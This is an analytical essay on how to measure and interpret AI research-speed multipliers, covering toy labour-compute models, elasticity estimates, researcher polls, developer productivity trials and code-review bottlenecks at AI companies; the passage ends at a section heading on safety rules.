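This score measures how efficiently a researcher uses experiments, while M, despite the similar name, compares the output of two whole labs. A score of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip, not that a lab could manage with half as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more time allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

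They ran Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier Anthropic model, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Setting for Opus 5.0 | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 |
| Max | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |
| Max, with "Super-Think" | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 |

At low effort, the model needs considerably more compute than the best human to reach the same result, but at max effort it appears to need less. Its low-effort score is level with that of GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort (0.59), and its Super-Think score is close to that of its successor, Opus 5.5. A score quoted for "Opus 5.0" without the effort setting therefore omits a difference as large as the one between several generations of models.

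Super-Think is a change to the scaffold, the software that runs the model and controls what it can do next. While an experiment runs, the change prevents the model from sitting idle until the model has produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished. Opus 5.0 used the extra time to predict results, write down when it would abandon an experiment, and read more of the literature.

The benefit of Super-Think is uncertain. In a comparison on six of the tasks, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient with Super-Think as at the max setting, and cost 53% more. (The 1.38x is lower than the table suggests because this comparison is smaller.) The 95% interval is 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain. The intervals in the table are also wide, mostly because results vary so much from task to task. That variation affects every setting, so the rise from low to max is more believable than the overlapping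 intervals make it look.

In the toy model, choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding experiment compute. In the base case, the lab has 4 units of labour in total, E is 1, and the lab's human experts choose the experiments, which gives an M of 1.6. If Opus 5.0 chooses them instead, and its TasteVal score applies to the whole lab, E rises to 1.29 and M to 1.95 at max effort. At low effort, E falls to 0.58 and M to 1.01, so the lab would do better to let its own experts choose.

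The score might not apply to a whole lab, however. TasteVal's tasks come with a quick, reliable way to score progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

TasteVal also leaves the tokens the Researcher produces out of its budget of 40 GPU-hours, which covers experiments and scoring. A real lab has to run its thinking models on chips that it could have used for experiments.

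### Copies take compute from experiments

To show this trade-off in the toy model, suppose the lab uses a share s of its research compute to run AI and the rest for experiments. Suppose also that AI labour, which here includes copies, speed and longer thinking, equals 60s. Then L = 1 + 60s and E = 1 − s, while the baseline lab still uses all its compute for experiments and produces 1.

| Share of research compute spent on AI | AI labour | Experiment compute | M |
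|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 12 | 0.80 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

For the same model, M ranges from 0.98 to 1.59. The 5% row has the same 3 units of AI labour as the base case, but M is 1.54 instead of 1.6 because the AI now takes compute from experiments. M peaks when the AI's share of compute is about 10%. At 50%, the lab has more AI labour than it can use and half the experiments, and it progresses more slowly than it would with no AI.

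The share of compute a lab spends on a model can outweigh a difference between models. If a better model does twice as much work with the same compute, a lab that spends 1% of its compute on it gets an M of 1.37, which is less than the 1.54 another lab gets by spending 5% on the weaker model.

M can also rise when a lab makes the same weights cheaper to run. OpenAI describes getting more output from the same hardware through methods that include caching and better low-level code. The Tribune reports that OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20% with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a lab in the toy model cut the cost of running AI by 20%, the same compute would provide 25% more AI labour. At a 5% share, M would rise from 1.54 to 1.58.

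Trammell's ceiling would increase the loss from giving copies too much compute. Suppose the lab's tools can coordinate only 3 units of AI labour. Giving copies more than 5% of compute then takes compute from experiments without adding useful labour, so at 10% M is 1.47 instead of 1.59, and at 20% it is 1.33. Having people check the copies' work could impose a similar limit.

Labs rarely publish the share of research compute they use to run AI, but evidence suggests it has changed quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6, which reported that "the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold" over the previous six months. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Free Press Journal reports that, as of mid-August, AI use by the typical research employee at OpenAI had risen 124-fold since December.

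The statement doesn't give the share at either end. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but its final value could be almost anything. In the toy model, growth from 0.01% to 1% raises M from 1.00 to 1.22, and growth from 0.05% to 5% raises it from 1.01 to 1.54. These figures are calculated for a fixed AI model, whereas OpenAI also had better models by the end of the six months. Even so, someone who measured M at the start and the end and credited the whole difference to better models would probably be badly wrong.

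### How much a better model adds

The share of spending also affects how much a lab gains when it switches to a better model. Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute used for research and C is the model's capability. The exponent γ (gamma) describes how far capability can substitute for compute. They scale C so that it grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. With γ = 0.2, switching to a model one point better is then equivalent to running 22% more copies of the old one, and switching to a model five points better is equivalent to running 2.7 times as many.

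To find the effect on research as a whole, they assume that the lab divides its budget among staff, experiments and inference in the most cost-effective way. A 1% increase in any input then raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending, so one more ECI point raises research effort by γ times inference's share. With γ = 0.2, the same one-point improvement adds 0.4% to research effort at a lab that spends 2% of its budget on inference, and 4% at a lab that spends 20%.

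Neither γ nor the inference share is well known. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on a 2023 Epoch AI study of how inference compute can replace training compute, and they warn that the estimate is out of date. They have no data on the inference share, so the 2% and 20% are only illustrations.

Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate from reported uplift is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the inference share is still low. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x productivity gain from Claude, and if that gain built up over 16 ECI points, each point added about 9%. With γ = 0.2, the formula would need an inference share of about 43% to produce that 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, which would explain part of the gap.

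Another possible explanation is that labs haven't yet found the most cost-effective share. In the toy model, the best share is about 10%. At that share, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research output by 0.10%, as the formula predicts. At a share of 1%, the lab is running far too little AI, so the same increase raises output by 0.14%, while the formula predicts 0.01% or less. A share that grows 100-fold in six months probably wasn't at its best level the whole time, so the formula may have greatly underestimated what a better model was worth to OpenAI at the beginning of 2026.

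## How much compute is available for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it by training a model on chips. Suppose she takes two days to write the code and the experiment runs for three. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, she has her result after 3.5 days instead of 5, so she works 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she would still wait three days for the result, so she could never work more than 1.67 times as fast.

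A researcher could start a second experiment while the first one runs, but that takes spare chips, and labs rarely have any. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, the big training run takes most of the compute and the research teams share the rest. While one team writes code, another team's experiments use the chips, so if AI helps every team finish its code sooner, the extra experiments have to wait. One of the five researchers from leading AI companies interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

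Extra research labour is therefore worth more at a lab with plenty of compute per researcher. Running AI copies uses some of that compute, as the previous section showed, so E here is the compute left for experiments.

### The same labour multiplier at three labs

Imagine three labs with the same staff and the same AI, which gives each of them a labour multiplier of 4. They differ only in how much experiment compute they have for each researcher on the baseline staff. In the toy model, L is 1 without AI and 4 with it:

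| Experiment compute (E) | Output without AI | Output with AI | M | Ceiling on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 5 |

The ceiling is the M that a lab would approach if it kept adding AI labour forever. Without AI, running experiments takes up 80% of the research time at the first lab, 50% at the second and 20% at the third. AI labour can shorten only the rest, so the first lab can't go more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

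These differences can matter more than the quality of the model. A weak model that raises research labour by half would give the third lab an M of 1.36, which the first lab can't reach with any amount of AI labour.

M depends on compute per researcher, so the size of a company's data centres is a poor guide to it by itself. If a lab quadruples both its chips and its staff, E stays the same, and so does M if the labour multiplier is unchanged.

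Both labs in the ratio must also have the same compute. Suppose a company adopts AI in the same year that it quadruples its experiment compute, so that E goes from 1 to 4, and its output rises from 1 to 4. With the new chips and no AI, its output would have been 1.6, so the multiplier M is 2.5, not 4, and the chips account for the other factor of 1.6.

### When compute cancels out

All of this assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, where the elasticity is 1, output with equal weights is the square root of L times the square root of E. The compute term then cancels out of M, so fourfold labour gives an M of 2 at every lab, and M has no ceiling.

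Above 1, the effect of compute reverses:

| Experiment compute (E) | M, elasticity 0.5 | M, elasticity 1 | M, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.78 |

With an elasticity of 2, extra labour helps a lab more when it has few chips, because the new researchers' work can replace experiments the lab lacks the chips to run. A lab with many chips can already make up for a shortage of people by running many automated experiments.

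So a claim about M has to specify experiment compute unless the elasticity is 1. Anyone who adjusts a multiplier from one lab to another also needs to know whether the elasticity is above or below 1, or the adjustment may go in the wrong direction.

### Estimating the elasticity from company spending

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, tries to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Its dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

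When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy more chips per employee, and the increase will be larger if chips can do much of what people do. Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it. The size of their response gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that each can easily replace the other.

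In their second version, Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of chips, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they had no good substitute for it. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like Kwa's left and right shoes.

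In the toy model's base case, where E is 1, fourfold labour gives an M of 2.3 if the elasticity is 2.58. If the elasticity is zero, M is 1, so the AI doesn't speed up research at all. Both elasticity estimates come from the same 27 observations.

The data are also weak, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They have no direct figures for research compute. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. A different but constant ratio would not distort their estimates. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments fixed in the data.

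The ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs, and 90% to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. The two sources' estimates differ widely, though they may define training differently.

Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but accounting for training compute completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

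Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, partly because of the data and partly because nobody knows whether a lab needs more experiment compute as its training runs grow. The two versions differ on this question, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't answer it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

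Asking managers how output changes with the number of researchers probably wouldn't reveal much about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. In the base case, doubling the researchers raises output by a factor of 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.41 if it is 1, and 1.46 if it is 2. A manager probably couldn't tell these apart. Ten times the researchers would give 1.82, 3.16 and 4.33, which are easy to distinguish, but no manager has seen their staff grow tenfold while compute stayed the same.

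### What happens to M as models grow

Whether E counts chips or near-frontier experiments also affects how M changes over time. In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experiment compute each triple every year. If E counts chips per researcher, it then stays at 1, so a labour multiplier of 4 gives an M of 1.6 both this year and next.

Training compute has been growing faster, at 4 to 5 times a year. If E counts near-frontier experiments per researcher, and each experiment needs 4.5 times as much compute as it did a year earlier, E falls from 1 to 0.22. The same labour multiplier then gives an M of 1.16. The lab would have to keep finding ways around the compute shortage to stop its multiplier from falling.

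*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on this question as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a scale that keeps increasing. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve their methods.

### What researchers expect

Kokotajlo and Lifland took their average overall speed-up of about 5x from interviews that Forethought conducted in March 2024. The imagined company has 30 copies of each employee working at 30 times human speed, which multiplies research labour by 900. It has enough extra compute to run the copies without taking any from experiments, and its normal compute supply keeps growing at the usual rate.

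Most of the five thought the time taken to run experiments would be the main constraint. Forethought summarises their estimates of the overall speed-up as between 2x and 20x, while Kokotajlo and Lifland give the range as about 1.5x to 20x.

In the toy model, changing only the elasticity reproduces most of this range. If labour increases 900-fold and software accounts for half of overall progress, an elasticity of 0.5 gives an M of 2 and an overall speed-up of 1.5x, the same as the lowest answer. Cobb-Douglas gives an M of 30 and an overall speed-up of 15.5x. The researchers may have had other reasons for disagreeing, but a modest disagreement about substitution would have been enough to produce most of the range.

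An elasticity of 0.8 gives an M of 8.2 and an overall speed-up of 4.6x, which is close to the average answer. If 0.8 is right, experiment compute matters less than the first table suggests. Quadrupling labour would then give the three labs multipliers of 1.68, 1.88 and 2.12 instead of 1.18, 1.6 and 2.5. However, the calculation treats 900 times the labour as 900 times as useful, and allowing for duplicated work would mean a higher elasticity.

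The interviewees' answers also depended on how Forethought asked the question. Besides a direct estimate, it asked for estimates of separate gains, such as those from fewer bugs or smaller experiments. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's separate estimates together, the average was 14x, almost three times the direct estimate. Forethought found all five interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

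### Two polls about losing compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much slower research would go with less compute. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median guess that a tenfold cut would reduce their own research speed to 60% of normal, with answers from 20% to 100%. Their median guess for a tenfold increase was that they would work only 1.18 times as fast. In a Twitter poll about the same increase, the median of 185 responses was between 1.2x and 2x, towards the high end of that range.

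In the Slack answers, losing compute would hurt much more than gaining it would help. An elasticity below 1 produces this pattern, and about 0.6 fits both medians. Six people's guesses about their own projects can't establish this, but they were at least asked directly what would happen if compute changed and the researchers stayed the same.

Safety research tends to need less compute than work on frontier models, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. They then extrapolated from a tenfold cut to a 30-fold one, to match researchers who work 30 times as fast. A footnote gives the result of 0.4 to the power log(30)/log(10) as 0.22, but the correct value is 0.26. Multiplying 30 by 0.26 gives a speed-up of about 7.7x, compared with the 7x they use in their estimate for a superhuman AI researcher.

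Correcting the error would raise that estimate from 26x to about 29x, a trivial change compared with its 90% interval of 8x to 139x. The other steps matter much more. If they had kept the poll's 60%, the same formula would have given 14x instead of 7.7x.

The formula also assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship, in which every further tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same proportion. This assumption excludes any ceiling on the speedup from faster researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is instead 0.5, and the weights are chosen so that a tenfold cut in compute still reduces research to 40% of its normal speed, researchers who work 30 times as fast make progress 5.1 times as fast. Their progress can never exceed 6 times the normal speed, however fast they work.

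Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagreed with each other about this step. After making the estimate, they realised that AI researchers don't need to sleep, so 30 times human speed could amount to 60 or 100 times as much work. Lifland would therefore raise the 7x to about 10x. Kokotajlo would leave it at 7x, partly because the poll asked about a tenfold cut and he is reluctant to extrapolate the answers to a 100-fold cut.

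### Getting more from the same chips

People who doubt that compute is a hard limit mostly argue that AI researchers would use it better. In the toy model, this raises E only for the lab with AI. If AI help doubles what that lab learns from each hour of chip time, it has L = 4 and E = 2. Its output is 2.67 and the baseline lab's is still 1, so M is 2.67. The ceiling of 2 applies only to a lab that adds labour without changing how it uses its chips.

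Some of the gain could come from moving compute between teams. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of a company whose most important team has 20% of the compute. If the company gave that team all the compute today, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because many chips would sit idle or do unimportant work while people wrote the next experiment. If AI could write the code almost instantly, the team could use the chips continuously and go about 5 times as fast. The company as a whole would gain less than that, because the other teams would have to wait.

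Labs can also run smaller experiments, as they already often do. Forethought's interviewees said that writing the code usually limits these experiments more than compute does, so abundant AI labour would help most with them. But some techniques work only in large models. One interviewee suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab that tested this technique only on small models might have rejected it.

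Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect less waste, since AI coders could catch bugs beforehand and watch the experiments that now often run overnight unattended. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would save. Large experiments don't lose much time to coding errors, because researchers usually find the errors in smaller runs first, and one view was that companies already use their chips very efficiently. But one researcher counted a badly chosen question as a bug. On that definition, avoiding bugs would save a lot, because people sometimes realize they asked the wrong question only when they see the results.

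The largest gain could come from choosing better experiments, and interviewees disagreed most about this. One thought that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, and that abundant AI labour might find more of them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland side with the optimists. In their survey of eight friends at AI companies, the median respondent thought that a company would make progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as its best researcher instead of its median one. The survey is tiny, but a large effect is plausible, because companies pay enormous salaries to a few people who use the same chips as everyone else. If the figure is even roughly right, labs with the same compute could progress at very different speeds.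 But it supports a high M only for AI with excellent judgement, because adding a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher doesn't give a lab the judgement of its best one.

Some delays would remain however many chips a lab had. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that a training run can take three months or more. A lab might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, or by finding methods that need less training, though nobody knows how much time either would save. Labs can also switch to research that needs little compute, but the multiplier then applies to a different kind of research.

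### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) uses a thought experiment to argue that compute is a weaker limit than it seems. It compares three companies that use the same total amount of compute, 10 million H100-years:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
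| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Typical mix at a fast-growing lab | World's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with fewer, slower and less talented staff.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done in its week than NormalCorp in its year, even though both have the same compute. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. If making the workforce this much worse slows progress by a factor of 10, making it better by a similar amount should speed progress up by a comparable factor. The essay's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speed-up of around 20x. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would gain very little has to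 explain why a workforce worse than today's would slow progress so much if a better one would barely speed it up.

The toy model implies that today's labs, which NormalCorp represents, sit right at the point where extra labour stops being useful, which would be quite a coincidence. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff, so it has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour. If its staff were as good as NormalCorp's, the toy model would have it produce 1/125 as much. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour but produces only twice as much. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with equal weights, the same changes in labour would cut output 16-fold and raise it 50-fold.

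The essay concedes several reasons why the two steps might not match:

- Large teams duplicate more work than small ones. The essay tries to allow for this by giving SlowCorp only 5 times fewer staff than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp 50 times more.
- A week is an awkward length of time for people, who need to settle into a project. SlowCorp may do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with how much labour it has.
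- SlowCorp loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp mainly improves the average ones. A few excellent people may matter more than a good average.
- Companies may already have a sensible balance of staff and compute. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps.

According to the essay, the last point probably doesn't make a big difference. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and a lack of people didn't stop the field from advancing. The essay argues that this shouldn't have happened if labour and compute worked only in a narrow range of proportions.

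A commenter replied that this argues against a weak version of the compute argument. If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, growth in chips proves little, because each experiment also came to need more compute and the number that labs could run did not rise in the same way. The same distinction separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

The essay's author answered that AutomatedCorp could choose a smaller frontier training run of about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest it could manage, and do many experiments close to that size. The company would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could recover in a few months if it moved 20 times as fast. The commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible, but doubted that researchers can learn everything they need from small models. He suggested that nobody could have developed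 reasoning models through experiments on GPT-2, because it wasn't capable enough for the experiments to show anything.

The comparison also requires people to imagine a company unlike any they have seen. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee, NormalCorp has 2,500, and AutomatedCorp has one. Today's methods suit roughly NormalCorp's ratio of chips to employees, and a company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position would waste most of its chips. If the whole field had developed with so few people and so many chips, it would have automated much more of its experimentation years ago. SlowCorp would then do better, so the expected gain from AutomatedCorp would be smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

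SlowCorp's researchers would have more chips than they could keep busy, but the researcher in Forethought's interviews described experiments waiting in a queue. This suggests that compute at real labs is already scarce enough for extra labour to be worth less than it would be at SlowCorp. Extra labour could still help, since researchers could choose better experiments to run. The argument makes a ceiling as low as 2 hard to believe, but the 20x estimate rests on one person's intuition about three imaginary companies and applies only to an AI workforce of that size, speed and quality.

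## How well the lab puts the model to work

Two labs can have the same model, the same number of copies and the same experiment compute and still get different multipliers, because they give the model different work and put different obstacles in its way. People call this integration or adoption, words too vague to compare. Someone quoting a multiplier can be more exact by stating:

- the share of tasks the lab gives the model, weighted by how long people would need to do them by hand
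- which tools, data and computer systems the model can use
- how much practice the staff have had at directing it
- how much of its work people check, and how long that takes
- what the lab's safety rules forbid

### Two labs with one model

Lab A and Lab B use the same model, which codes ten times as fast as their staff. Before AI, coding took half of research time at both labs. Lab A now gives the model 80% of its coding, and Lab B gives it 40%.

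Take 100 hours of research from before AI. At Lab A, 50 of those hours went on things other than coding and still do. People still do 10 hours' worth of coding by hand, and the model needs 4 hours for the other 40 hours' worth. The total is 64 hours, so the labour multiplier is 100/64, or 1.56. Lab B needs 50 + 30 + 2 = 82 hours. Putting the labour multipliers into the toy model, with E at 1, gives M:

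| | Hours needed | Labour multiplier | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 64 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Lab A, with time for review | 73 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Lab B | 82 | 1.22 | 1.10 |

In the middle row, checking the model's code uses up a quarter of the 36 hours that Lab A saved. If it used up half, Lab A would be no faster than Lab B would be with no checking.

A model that codes 100 times as fast as its staff would raise Lab B's M only from 1.10 to 1.11, whereas copying Lab A's habits would raise it to 1.22. Even with a model that only doubled coding speed, Lab A would stay slightly ahead of Lab B.

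### Which tasks to hand over

Giving the model more work doesn't always help. In METR's trial from early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Those tools are now far out of date, but any model will slow down some tasks. If Lab A handed over the last 20% of its coding, and those tasks took 19% longer than by hand, its labour multiplier would fall from 1.56 to 1.52.

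METR's follow-up trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits).

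Besides losing the people who refused to work without AI, the trial lost many of the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The missing tasks are the ones a lab like Lab A would hand over first, so the trial is weak evidence of how much such a lab gains. Its participants were open-source developers working on their own projects, not staff at AI companies.

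The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of tasks it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure counts lines, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is like Lab A. A thousand lines of routine code from a model can save an engineer less time than fifty difficult ones.

### Tools, access and practice

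What a model can do for a lab also depends on which systems it can access. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Without access to the cluster, the same model could only have suggested settings for the engineer to try.

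Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared successive generations of coding tools, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The underlying models also improved between generations, so these gains are not due to the tools alone.

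Practice matters too, and the best evidence comes from a mid-sized business software company. Its chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check.) The company is not an AI lab, but it gave staff coding tools with no spending limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

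The company reached its target after ten months, with 44.3 pull requests per active developer in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Very little changed when the target was announced. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew to roughly 1.5x after three months and 2x after nine. The main estimate, which excludes anything that affected the whole company in the same month, is 1.46x. A lab in the toy model that got this much coding uplift, and had spent half of its research time on coding, would have a labour multiplier of 1.19 and an M of 1.09.

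The 1.46x estimate is uncertain. Other methods give an average effect of adoption between 1.14x and 1.42x. Developers also chose how much to use AI, and more productive developers may use it more. But the gains don't seem to come from gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer working time explains at most a fifth of the increase.

Three new Claude models came out during the study, but He and colleagues couldn't work out how much each one had added. Every release coincided with a steep rise in use of the tools, and when they tested a made-up release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. So even with 28 months of records, nobody can say how much of this company's gain came from better models and how much from people learning to use them. Someone comparing two multipliers from one lab, a year apart, will usually have much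 less data.

The code also made a difference. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason. METR's follow-up doesn't fit this pattern well, because the new recruits brought smaller and less mature projects yet showed the smaller gain. That is weak evidence, however, because the study had wide intervals and missing tasks. A figure from a lab that started last year still may not apply to one with ten years of tangled training code.

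### From written code to finished work

Writing code is an early step in making software, and Demirer and colleagues found that the gain shrinks at almost every later one. With all three kinds of tool, output per developer rose as follows:

| Measure | Output with AI, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
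| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

They also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With equal weights on the two, an unlimited supply of code would then raise a stage's output by only 26%. (This elasticity is separate from the one between research labour and experiment compute in the toy model. A lab can run into both limits, first in turning code into research labour and then in turning labour into progress.)

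The developers on GitHub were not doing AI research, so the 1.3x may not carry over to it. A researcher can run a rough script once and throw it away, without preparing a release or finding users. But research has its own slow later stages, in which someone has to read the results, decide whether to believe them and choose what to do next.

The closest evidence for engineers at an AI company is Epoch AI's analysis of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each merged pull request by hand, took the median estimate, and added up the hours for each contributor and day. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

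The 2% is two days out of 101, so the comparison with the last quarter of 2025, when the figure was 1% of 578 days, is firmer. Even in the latest quarter, the work on 75% of days came to less than 12 hours' worth. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates of the hours was also 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the result as only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The estimates leave out meetings and time spent waiting for review, and Codex is a product for customers, so the analysis doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research went.

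### Who checks the code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped by checking less of it by hand:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
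| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Once people started reviewing an AI-written pull request, it took about 20% longer to merge than a comparable one by the same author.

This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these crude measures would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain later. Research labs face another danger because, while a customer may report a bug in a product, a bug in an experiment can produce a believable wrong result that nobody questions.

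Anthropic ran into the same limit. It says that "human code review has become a new bottleneck" as its staff produce more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That makes it useful to human reviewers but a poor replacement for them, although the engineers who reviewed those changes had missed all of the bugs.

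Other AI developers also seem to be paying less attention to each code change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 179 AI developers and from 45 larger organisations with AI projects. Over time, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, both on code with signs of AI use and on code without them. They also checked AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect which contributors use AI more than it reflects how reviewers treat AI-written code. Companies may review their private research code quite differently.

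A single figure for M can therefore hide the effect of review. In the two-lab example, Lab A could raise its M from 1.16 back to 1.22 tomorrow by skipping all review. Its research might suffer later, when errors turned up in results that other work relied on, but a multiplier measured next week wouldn't reflect that harm.

### When safety rules keep the model out

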